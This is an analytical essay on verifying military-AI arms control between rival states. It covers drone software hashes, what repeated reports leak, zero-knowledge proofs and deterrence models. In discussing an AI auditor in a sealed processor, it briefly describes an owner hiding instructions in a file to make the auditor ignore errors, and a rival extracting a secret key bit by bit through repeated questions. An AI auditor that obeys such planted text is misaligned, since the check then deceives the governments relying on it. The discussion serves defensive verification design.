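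Many AI models give better answers without further training when they spend longer reasoning, which uses more computing power but leaves the weights unchanged. A monitor looking for training would record only ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover how countries run their models as well as how they train them. A small drone has little time or computing power for long reasoning, so this gap matters more for systems that plan operations or choose targets in advance.

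### Sites that admit no outsiders

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Sensors on individual chips, cameras and supervised recordings all require somebody to go inside the data centre. But governments would be least willing to allow that in military data centres.

A power meter could go on the supply cable outside the fence, much as American inspectors watched the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk. Two rivals might agree to do all large military training at a few named sites with such meters, and to rely on checks of the weapons themselves for smaller changes. The meters wouldn't reveal what either side was training, but a large run at a site where none had been declared would be a reason to ask questions.

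If a government refused even the meter, its rival would have to depend mainly on its own spies and satellites. Of all the layers of verification, national intelligence depends least on the other side's cooperation, but its findings are hard for third parties to check. A government that accused a rival of secretly retraining the rival's weapons might have to reveal its sources to be believed.

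## What repeated verification reveals to the other side

Governments keep foreign inspectors out of military sites partly because an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn others. An inspector counting AI chips in a data centre might also find out which security systems protect it, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns. Automatic reports would keep inspectors away most of the time, but the rival would receive information every day instead of a few times a year, and could store and compare all of it.

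### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries seldom limit their weapons because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

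Their mathematical model shows why software needs so much access. One country promises not to arm, and another monitors it. Suppose that in any given period an attempt to cheat costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and that monitors catch a failed attempt with probability τ. Success would gain the cheat G, and S is the most that the deal can offer it for complying. Leaving out the model's small discount for delay, the country complies only if

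[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the violation comes to light if it succeeds or if monitors catch it. The right side is its expected gain. If S is 10, G is 20 and k is 1, monitors must catch at least 12.5% of failed attempts when the chance of success is 20%, and at least half when it is 40%. A change that crews can install overnight has a high chance of success.

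The upper limit on access depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn while checking. In 1932 the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and in 1933 the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the shortage had been revealed, France might have stopped believing in the British guarantee it relied on against German attack. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could watch battleships being built without permission, but they reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies.

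How often inspectors come matters too. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA reasoned that more frequent and thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but risk more "sensitive disclosures by the US". But Coe and Vaynman's own model treats the military value of a given level of access as fixed. That assumption fits yearly visits to the same missile plant better than daily reports, because old reports become more valuable to a rival who can compare them with new ones.

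Their cases come from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though this doesn't mean the trade-off caused that share. They also had much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. Their model is more optimistic than the Nitze standard in one respect, since a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, even if the rival could respond only slowly. They compare the deal with having no deal, in which case the country would arm anyway.

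### A year of reports from 200 drones

The fleet in the earlier example has 200 drones at ten bases. Suppose each drone sends the rival one report a day, containing its serial number, its base and separate hashes of its control software, model weights and settings. Over a year the rival receives 73,000 reports. It cannot read a single file, but it could notice patterns like these:

| Pattern in the reports | What the rival could infer |
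|---|---|
| New weights appear 12 times, about 30 days apart | How often the owner retrains the model, and when to expect the next version |
| Two bases always receive new files first | Which units test new software, or would fight first |
| After a flaw in a common component becomes public, 150 drones change within a week and 50 take four weeks | Which drones probably remained open to attack, and for how long |
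| Usually 30 drones fail to report, but one week only 5 do | About 85% of the fleet is normally available, and the owner can raise this to 97.5% |
| A routine update takes 14 days to reach every drone, but one during a crisis takes 2 | How quickly the owner can prepare the fleet for war |

Each inference could be wrong. A drone may miss a report because it is in repair, on exercise or keeping radio silence, and a new hash doesn't show which flaw an update fixed. The owner might also delay some updates to mislead the rival. But a rival that had secretly found a flaw in the owner's software could watch the hashes. As long as they stayed the same, it would know that the owner had not fixed the flaw.

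Similar leaks occur in civilian research. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the timing of jobs on a shared scientific instrument can reveal a laboratory's research strategy even if outsiders cannot see its data or models.

### Reporting less often, or later

The owner could hide much of this by combining or delaying reports, without leaving gaps in the checks. Each drone could still measure itself every ten minutes, and a computer that both sides had examined could combine a week's 1,008 measurements from each drone into one answer for the fleet.

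| Arrangement | What it hides | Age of the rival's newest information |
|---|---|---|
| Daily hashes from each drone, sent at once | None of the patterns above | Up to 1 day |
| Hashes from each drone, sent weekly without daily dates | The order of updates within a week, and short absences | Up to 7 days |
| Daily hashes, released after 30 days | Which drones are missing or unpatched now, but not past patterns | 30 to 31 days |
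| One weekly yes or no for the whole fleet | Which drones changed, where and when | Up to 7 days |

If a forbidden change took 20 days to exploit, the rival in the earlier example could wait 12 days to learn of it. Weekly reports would arrive in time, but reports delayed by 30 days would be too late. If exploiting the change took one night, even daily reports would come too late for a seven-day response, so by the Nitze standard the rival would lose little by accepting weekly ones. It might still want a few hours' notice to put its forces on alert.

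Older reports also make routine changes harder to follow, because under the earlier formula a month-old record is much less likely to be accurate than a week-old one.

A yes-or-no answer would hide little if the rival could still read the date of every update in the shared log. The owner could add a sealed entry to the log at the same time each day and leave most entries empty, much as the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues sends data at fixed times. This would hide routine updates, but the owner would still have to give eight days' notice of material ones. Even *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a new design for private checks on commercial AI services, lists model updates among the things it openly reveals.

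Alternatively, the detailed reports could go to a third party, which would tell the rival only whether the fleet complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, provided both sides trust the third party. Iraq had good reason to distrust the UN teams that inspected it in the 1990s, because the CIA reportedly infiltrated them.

### Daley's loop

In August 2026 Daley argued that these problems feed one another. His case is an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but the argument also fits the drones:

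1. The owner fears espionage, so it replaces daily hashes with a weekly yes or no.
2. The rival now has less evidence and more doubt. It cannot tell whether a "no" means one damaged memory chip or 200 converted drones.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this doubt and demand a higher standard, such as hourly reports from every drone.
4. Hourly reports would reveal more than daily ones did, so the owner's fear of espionage grows.

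Better analysis can make the loop worse, because software that finds a forbidden change in the reports can also find an army's habits in them, especially when the reports are combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The owner also has to consider what a future AI system might infer from reports the rival has kept for years.

Iraq's experience resembled this loop. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein, not weapons. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and demanded more access, which made Saddam less safe.

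The INF Treaty shows that countries can escape the loop. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It settled for less certainty, with access to one Soviet missile plant and a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and they accepted more embarrassment. But the sensor worked because the missiles had fixed physical differences, and two versions of a drone's software may have none.

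### How much verification is enough

Daley takes the third step of his loop from Gallagher's *The politics of verification* (1999), a history of nuclear test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's reading, instruments can establish how likely a violation is to escape notice, but politicians decide whether that likelihood is acceptable. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was about a decision of this kind.

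His best example is cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The trick was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and what would happen to a country that got caught, and the science didn't settle which side's standard was right.

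*The politics of verification* (1993), an earlier article with the same title as Gallagher's book, goes further and argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, and that the main obstacle to further limits on testing was the unwillingness of several US administrations.

Coe and Vaynman instead think domestic politics becomes so difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will allow inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, a way to check drones without exposing secrets should make agreement much easier. If the 1993 article is right, opponents would move on to another doubt. The INF case gives some support to Coe and Vaynman, since a less intrusive inspection plan helped produce a treaty.

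Countries might be especially reluctant to accept an agreement that only required them to report changes, without limiting any weapons. A SIPRI book on verification summarises the early Cold War Soviet view that checking military activities without disarmament amounted to espionage. A government that had to report every new targeting model while its rival gave up nothing might reach the same conclusion.

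### Revealing only the answer

Lawfare published an optimistic reply arguing that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. One country would run an agreed program on its private data, and the other would see only the result and proof that the right program had run on the right data. Researchers have built several versions of this idea, but each protects less when the checks are repeated or the cheater is a government.

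Hashes are the simplest version, but they hide a file only if nobody can guess its contents. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which describes certifying software by showing the verifier only hashes and a verdict, states this assumption. A drone's targeting model is far too large to guess, but a settings file that says only whether the confirmation rule is on or off has two possible versions, so the rival could hash both and see which matched. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it would prevent this. *Attestable Audit* also warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. An agreement could deal with that by fixing reporting times in advance and treating a missing report as a failure.

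Narrow questions can cover more than hashes. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts an AI auditor inside a sealed processor, where it reads the owner's files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals no more than 80 bits. The owner keeps a log of everything the auditor read, which is one way to provide what Daley calls filterability, the inspected side's ability to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed.

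The 80-bit limit applies to one session. A rival could ask whether the first bit of a secret 256-bit key is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. At 40 questions a day, it would have the whole key in a week. The owner would therefore need to limit the total bits revealed over the life of the agreement, or keep such keys where the auditor can't read them. Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, using AI models run by outside companies. No air force would give such models access to its targeting software. An owner could also hide instructions in a file telling the auditor to ignore errors. The system can't prevent this, although it would record that the auditor had read the file.

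A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A drone's owner might use one to prove that the drone's software is on an agreed list of permitted versions, without revealing which version it is.

According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), existing methods of proving what a large model does can take hundreds of seconds for each query to a model with billions of parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only samples, which makes cheating more likely to go undetected. According to *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), the public statement being proved can itself reveal the secret system if only one system could satisfy it. The time needed to prepare the proof may also depend on the secret system, so the owner should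 send every proof at a fixed time.

Repeated proofs also reveal more than a single one. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, calculates that each pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit. Daily results for each of the 200 drones would therefore reveal up to 73,000 bits a year, compared with up to 52 for a weekly result covering the whole fleet. These are upper limits, and a fleet that always passed would reveal very little. The number of bits is also a poor guide to military harm, since one failed check just before a war could matter more than a year of passes.

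Direct measurements of leakage are still narrow. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced it in six limited verification tasks, but he doesn't think this shows that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile government. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* explains that testing a system with attacks can prove that it leaks more than its designers promised but can't prove that it is safe, because someone may find a better attack.

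Most of these methods also depend on hardware that a government could try to open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that commercial attestation still falls substantially short of resisting a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. Nuclear inspections offer some hope, since Baker notes that countries have allowed inspectors and video cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, with a wide range of precautions. But repeated verification of military AI could reveal which systems a rival could currently hack, a risk that cameras watching centrifuges do not pose.

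Daley wants rivals to test candidate verification systems before their negotiating positions become fixed, as an international group of scientists did over two decades for the nuclear test ban. For the drones, each side could give the other's analysts a year's worth of simulated reports and ask what they could infer. The analysts would have a reason to keep their best inferences to themselves, so each government would also need its own experts to try to work out what its reports reveal.

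## Whether deterrence can rest on a verified state

How much two rivals need to verify depends on what deters them from attacking each other. If each has nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, an attacker has to expect retaliation whatever software its drones run. The victim does not need to notice a software change before the attack, because it can retaliate afterward.

This would no longer hold if software could find the submarines, or cut them off from the leaders who order a launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI could do such things. Some analysts worry that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce a missile defence that lets nothing through. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures could thwart even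 an AI far more intelligent than people.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that AI could help an adversary find new weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them, though they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If an adversary found a new weakness every few years, the repairs would come too late. They would rather prepare several means of retaliation that do not share the same weaknesses, though they accept that this could set off an arms race.

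Two nuclear powers that only wanted to protect their ability to retaliate could therefore ignore most drone software. They would care about programs that track submarines, guide missile defences or attack command networks, but those are among the programs a government would be least willing to show a rival.

A country that relies on conventional forces needs to know much more. To judge whether it could hold a border or an island for the first week of a war, it has to estimate how many enemy drones can fly, how well they find targets and whether they keep working when it jams their radio links. Software affects all three. Jamming can stop the 200 drones in the earlier example if they need an operator's order to fire, but a defense plan that relies on jamming could fail as soon as an update lets them fire by themselves.

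### The warning-time test

Under the Nitze standard, detection (D) and response (R) together must take no longer than the rival needs to exploit a change (E). Adding the time needed to assess the evidence (A) gives the warning-time test:

D + A + R ≤ E.

The table applies this to cases from the earlier examples and adds a defender that has prepared to react much faster.

| Change | D | A | R | Total | E | Result |
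|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden 30-day training run, with monitors on the chips | 2 days | 1 day | 7 days | 10 days | 30 days | Passes |
| Ten crews rewire 200 drones, with a visit every 12 days | Up to 12 days | 1 day | 7 days | Up to 20 days | 20 days | Just passes |
| New software installed overnight, with hourly reports | 1 hour | 1 day | 7 days | About 8 days | 12 hours | Fails |
| The same software, with a defender on constant alert | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours | Passes |

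In the last case the defender passes by reacting faster, without more frequent inspections. But two hours leave little time to repeat a measurement or ask the other government for an explanation. The defender would have to scatter its aircraft in response to evidence that usually has an innocent cause, and its crews could not stay on alert indefinitely.

The defender could also build its defences on the assumption that the rival's drones are already autonomous. It would then need no warning of an update to the release software, because it would already be prepared for one. But it would have to pay for a larger force, and the rival might build more drones in reply. Verification would save money if it worked, but the defender's security would not depend on it.

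### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. No authority can enforce promises between countries, so a country that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

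Suppose two countries have one unit of something valuable to divide in each of two periods, and they can fight in either period. Each loses 0.1 units by fighting, whoever wins, and the winner of a first-period war takes both units. The first country has a 0.7 chance of winning in the first period, but its rival is preparing a change that will cut this to 0.2 in the second.

If the first country fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period the rival will be strong enough to set the terms, and it need only offer what the first country could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than 1.3, so the first country attacks.

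A smaller shift gives the opposite result. If the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, war now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1, and peace is worth up to 1 + (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.2. The rival can therefore prevent war by conceding enough in the first period. It would want to, because it would keep at least 0.8 from peace and could expect only 0.7 from war.

Under the general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. Overnight software changes matter so much because a large shift may leave no time for the gradual concessions that could make up for it.

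The example's result depends on its assumptions. If the first country could somehow keep everything the two countries saved by avoiding a second-period war, it would get 0.3 in that period, and peace would tie with war at 1.3. A higher cost of war also favours peace. At a cost of 0.5, fighting now is worth 0.9 and peace is worth up to 1.0, because the first country's share cannot fall below zero. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than that. Rendall and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless AI work. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage.

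In this argument, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it misjudges its rival or expects an invasion. Fearon points out that the two sides can agree completely about who is stronger now and who soon will be. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russian military power was growing and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger.

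An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem without any new weapons. Suppose two evenly matched countries each have a 60% chance of winning if they attack first, and war destroys 10% of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 54% of the total from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 54% to accept peace, and they cannot both have it. If war destroyed 20%, each would need only 48%, and an even split would be stable. Software that made surprise attacks more effective could therefore bring two countries closer to war even if both installed it at the same time.

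Fearon also notes that a rising country may gain by limiting its own new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. A country whose drones could become autonomous overnight therefore has a selfish reason to design them so that conversion takes weeks, provided it can prove it has done so.

### What an out-of-date snapshot adds

In the example, both countries knew that the shift was coming. With software, the first country would usually have to guess. Suppose the two now split each unit 70–30, in line with their strength, and the rival says it is preparing nothing. If this is true, peace is worth 1.4 to the first country. If the rival is secretly preparing the change, the first country will get 0.7 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, or 0.8 in all. War now is still worth 1.3. With q for the chance that the rival is lying, peace is worth

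1.4 − 0.6q,

and war looks better once q is above one in six.

An inspection helps if it keeps q below that level. When inspectors confirm that 200 drones still have separate release wiring, a secret conversion of the fleet is at least 20 days from completion. But if new software is enough to convert the drones, an inspection hardly lowers q, because inspectors can confirm what is installed, while the first country is worried about a file that may be stored elsewhere.

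Even innocent changes reduce the assurance an inspection provides. If damaging changes happened at random, once every 30 days on average, q would pass one in six about five and a half days after a visit.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. If such investments were visible, the threat of preventive war would deter them and peace would prevail. When a country can invest undetected, it may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

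Applied to software, their argument implies that the threat of a preventive strike can deter only a change that takes long enough to interrupt. It might deter a month-long training run that monitors would notice on the second day. It cannot deter an overnight installation in the same way, because the installation would be finished before anyone had evidence of it.

### Leads too short to fight over

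A government might decide that a lead which could appear overnight could also disappear within weeks. Suppose each period in the example lasts a year, and the rival's update puts it ahead for only 14 days before the first country finds a countermeasure. For those two weeks, the first country would get terms worth 0.1 a year instead of 0.7, a loss of about 0.02. Fighting now would leave it 0.1 worse off than an undisturbed peace, so the rival's lead would have to last about two months before war became the better choice.

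There are reasons to expect short leads. Ukrainian companies, as described earlier, retrain their small models as the enemy changes its camouflage. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss AI that could match the best human experts at every mental task. They note that losing a race to build it would be much less frightening if the winner could not then dominate everyone else. The losers might catch up in time.

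This should reassure the country that has fallen behind more than it restrains the one that is ahead. A government that expects its advantage to last two weeks is, in Powell's terms, temporarily strong, and may want to lock in a gain before its power declines. Its lead is probably useless if a war would take six months to win, but may be very valuable if it could seize an island in four days and then defend it. So the argument depends on how long the lead lasts compared with the operation it would make possible.

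Cyberweapons offer a partial comparison. A typical cyberweapon relies on a flaw in the target's software, so it may stop working once the target repairs the flaw. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* argues that the "transitory nature" of cyberweapons' ability to cause harm differs from that of other weapons in both degree and kind, and depends partly on the flaw, the attacker's access and the harmful code itself. Cyberweapons are not necessarily single-use, though. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that an attacker can reuse one until the victim has detected the attack, found the flaw, analysed the weapon, and created and installed a patch. A stealthy design can lengthen that time.

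The owner of such a weapon cannot show it to a rival without helping the rival defend itself. The weapon is therefore a poor basis for deterrence, and its owner has a reason to use it before someone fixes the flaw. Forbidden drone software, by contrast, still works after a rival discovers it. A rival that detects the conversion gains time to prepare, but the drones remain just as dangerous until the rival has a countermeasure.

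### When uncertainty deters and when it misleads

If neither side can be sure what the other's weapons will do tomorrow, both may hesitate to start a war. Fearon provides some support for this by considering military technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. Such technology can make war less attractive to both sides if they care most about survival, because even a favourable gamble might destroy them. Frequent software updates could have this effect if commanders on both sides doubted their own weapons as much as the enemy's.

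Uncertainty did not make Russia cautious in 1904. Its leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, as did most European observers. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about 50% if Japan attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

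Governments with AI-enabled forces would face the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

Uncertainty deters leaders who think about how badly a war might go, but not those who have mistaken a guess for knowledge. An old inspection report could make that mistake more likely. A minister who reads that all 200 enemy drones need an operator's order may not ask whether the inspectors wrote this yesterday or in the spring. Putting an expiry date on every finding would be a simple precaution.

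### Responding in kind

An agreement that provides only verification can end at any moment, but Aarne and Petrie argue that it may still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops cooperating.

Their model concerns a race between two powers to develop advanced AI. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, winning the race a value of 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. They put the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe at 10%. If P is the chance that the side which cheats first goes on to win, cheating is worth

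1.5 × 0.9 × P.

This is below 1 as long as P is less than 74%. Faster detection keeps P closer to 50%, because the other side can start racing sooner. But the result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on P falls to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. Allowing for this could make cheating more tempting in some cases.

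One reason to prefer verification to hardware that enforces the rules is that a country can respond to cheating sooner. If one country secretly discovers how to bypass enforcement, the other remains bound by the rules and may need a long time to free its own chips. With verification alone, the other country can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the cheating. But the whole agreement can then collapse very suddenly, leaving both sides free to do everything it had restricted.

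With near-real-time checks, a cheater would have to achieve something decisive within perhaps a few hours, which Aarne and Petrie do not consider particularly plausible at present. That judgement is reasonable for developing AI but less reassuring for drones, which could destroy parked aircraft in one night. If two countries each have 200 convertible drones and exchange hourly reports, the second can begin converting its fleet soon after the first does. This deters cheating only if the second fleet survives the night. Hardened shelters and additional bases might therefore help the agreement more than increasing the frequency of reports would.

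Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that countries could offer. The first preserves the balance of power, for instance through limits on computing. The second ensures that one country's AI will not threaten another's sovereignty, for instance by undermining its nuclear deterrent. A country with a lead in AI would much prefer to offer the second kind, since it could keep most of its lead. But verifying that nobody in a country is working on an unforeseen way to defeat nuclear forces might require monitoring that country's entire research system. A country that is behind has more leverage now than it will have later, so it may insist on the first kind.

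### Assurance for a limited time

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made it easy to do so. They note that adversaries might expect any American advantage to be temporary. To prevent a war now, the assurance would then have to remain credible only until the situation changed.

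Suppose a country needs six months to build a defence against autonomous drones. If its rival seals the drones' release circuits for those six months and lets inspectors check the seals, the country has no reason to attack during that time for fear that the rival will convert the drones. The two countries do not have to agree on what happens in ten years.

Patell and Guest also argue that adversaries' doubts make assurance easier. An adversary may doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it first, and that Washington would use it against that adversary. If the adversary gave each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones came true, it would see a 22% chance of the outcome it fears, above the one-in-six threshold in the earlier example. Persuading it to lower only the last figure to 40% would reduce the overall chance to about 14%, low enough for it to prefer peace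 to war.

Such assurances could fail if powerful AI makes a country so dominant that a penalty for breaking its promise, though large by today's standards, looks trivial. They could also fail if leaders change, or if the same leaders want different things once they have more power. Public promises are therefore weak, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one made to an adversary. In principle, they have more confidence in measures that make the feared action difficult or impossible, but they think many of these would be hard to build. Separate release wiring would be a modest measure of this kind that engineers could install now.

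### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that inspectors could count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and agencies would make the United States comply. They would deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and develop American AI as quickly as possible.

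Their best historical evidence is that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the political will to enforce it effectively. In such a case R is infinite, so better detection cannot satisfy the warning-time test. Designers of a verification system should be able to explain why governments would act on its warnings.

Their argument about inspection is much weaker for weapons than for general AI models. Inspectors could not tell from a data centre's inventory whether a model had been used for legal work or fraud, but they could examine the wiring between a drone's computer and its weapon release. The prediction that China would cheat is also a judgement about its leaders' intentions, based mainly on trade disputes and other countries' conduct.

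Denial also has problems. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the advantage from controlling these supplies would last five to ten years, and they describe how badly the present controls leak. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A government that relies on denial therefore also has to verify where chips go, without the other side's help. If denial succeeded, China's leaders would expect to fall steadily further behind, and Fearon and Powell expect preventive wars in that situation. Dodge and Hochberg might answer that American superiority would deter Beijing from starting one. That would depend on how damaging China's leaders thought the war would be and how bad a peace they expected.

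### Responding to a failed or missed check

Whatever two countries agree to, drones will sometimes report the wrong hash or fail to report at all. The responses most likely to preserve stability protect the worried country if the alarm is real and do little harm if it is false. The two countries could agree on these responses in advance.

| What the rival notices | First response | If there is no good explanation |
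|---|---|---|
| One drone reports an undeclared hash | Ask for a second measurement and an explanation within a day | Inspect that drone |
| A few drones miss the reporting deadline | Ask where they are and collect their stored records | Visit the base |
| A whole fleet changes or goes silent at once | Disperse aircraft, alert air defences and contact the other government | Suspend its own reports and lift the matching limits in stages |
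| Inspectors confirm a deliberate violation | Demand that the owner reverse it and accept extra inspections for a fixed time | Impose limited penalties, and prepare to leave the agreement |

Dispersing aircraft is worth doing even when the alarm is probably false. If it means losing 0.002 units but would prevent the 0.6-unit loss in the earlier example, it makes sense whenever the chance of a real conversion is above one in 300, whereas war made sense only above one in six. Between those two figures, a country has good reason to disperse its aircraft but no good reason to attack. Dispersal also reduces what the rival could gain by striking first.

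The rival might still mistake a dispersal for preparations to attack. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on a list of defensive steps, leaving out anything that looks like loading weapons, and announcing each step as they take it. If a country instead responded to a missed report by converting its own drones the same night, it would be less protected and would frighten its rival more.

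Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a small violation, the offender could try to rebuild trust by temporarily offering more transparency and accepting more intrusive inspections. They warn that this would be hard, because the discovery of one secret data centre raises the question of how many others there are.

Limited precautions may even make later cooperation more convincing. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining country that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining country practises limited containment, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to cooperate. The article concludes that cooperation then becomes a more credible sign of good intentions, which can dissuade the declining country from a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. For the drones, this would favour keeping air defences strong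 during the agreement rather than dismantling them as a gesture of trust.

### Evidence that would settle some of the disagreement

Several of these disputes depend on times that could be measured. Armed forces could record how long a unit takes to use a new software version effectively after installing it. E is long enough for verification to help if crews need three weeks of exercises that a rival can watch, but not if they can fight effectively with the new version the next morning. Records from Ukraine could show how long each side's software advantages lasted before the other adapted. If they typically lasted ten days, that would support those who think such advantages are not worth a war, unless the records also showed commanders rushing to exploit them.

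It is harder to find out how leaders would react. Historical statistics have not settled the matter because the theory is about how leaders expect the balance of power to change, and most data measure how it did change. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out this problem and develops a statistical model to address it. Fearon knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances in a war because an adversary had refused to back down, although they often changed their minds about its willingness to fight. If leaders seldom revise their estimates of their chances during a crisis, a new inspection report may influence them less than the designers of the inspections hope.

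War games could test how the age of a verification report affects deterrence. Organisers could give some teams a day-old report on the enemy's drones, others a month-old report and others none, while keeping the real forces identical. If the teams with old reports attacked most often, stale verification would be a danger in itself. If the teams with no report attacked least, that would support the view that uncertainty deters. Players do not risk their own cities, so the results would need cautious interpretation.

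A limited trial agreement would be the fairest test of Dodge and Hochberg's objection. Two countries could declare the release wiring of a single type of drone, allow inspections for two years and publish every dispute. If either country refused to admit inspectors, or chose to ignore a proven violation by the other, that would support Dodge and Hochberg's prediction.
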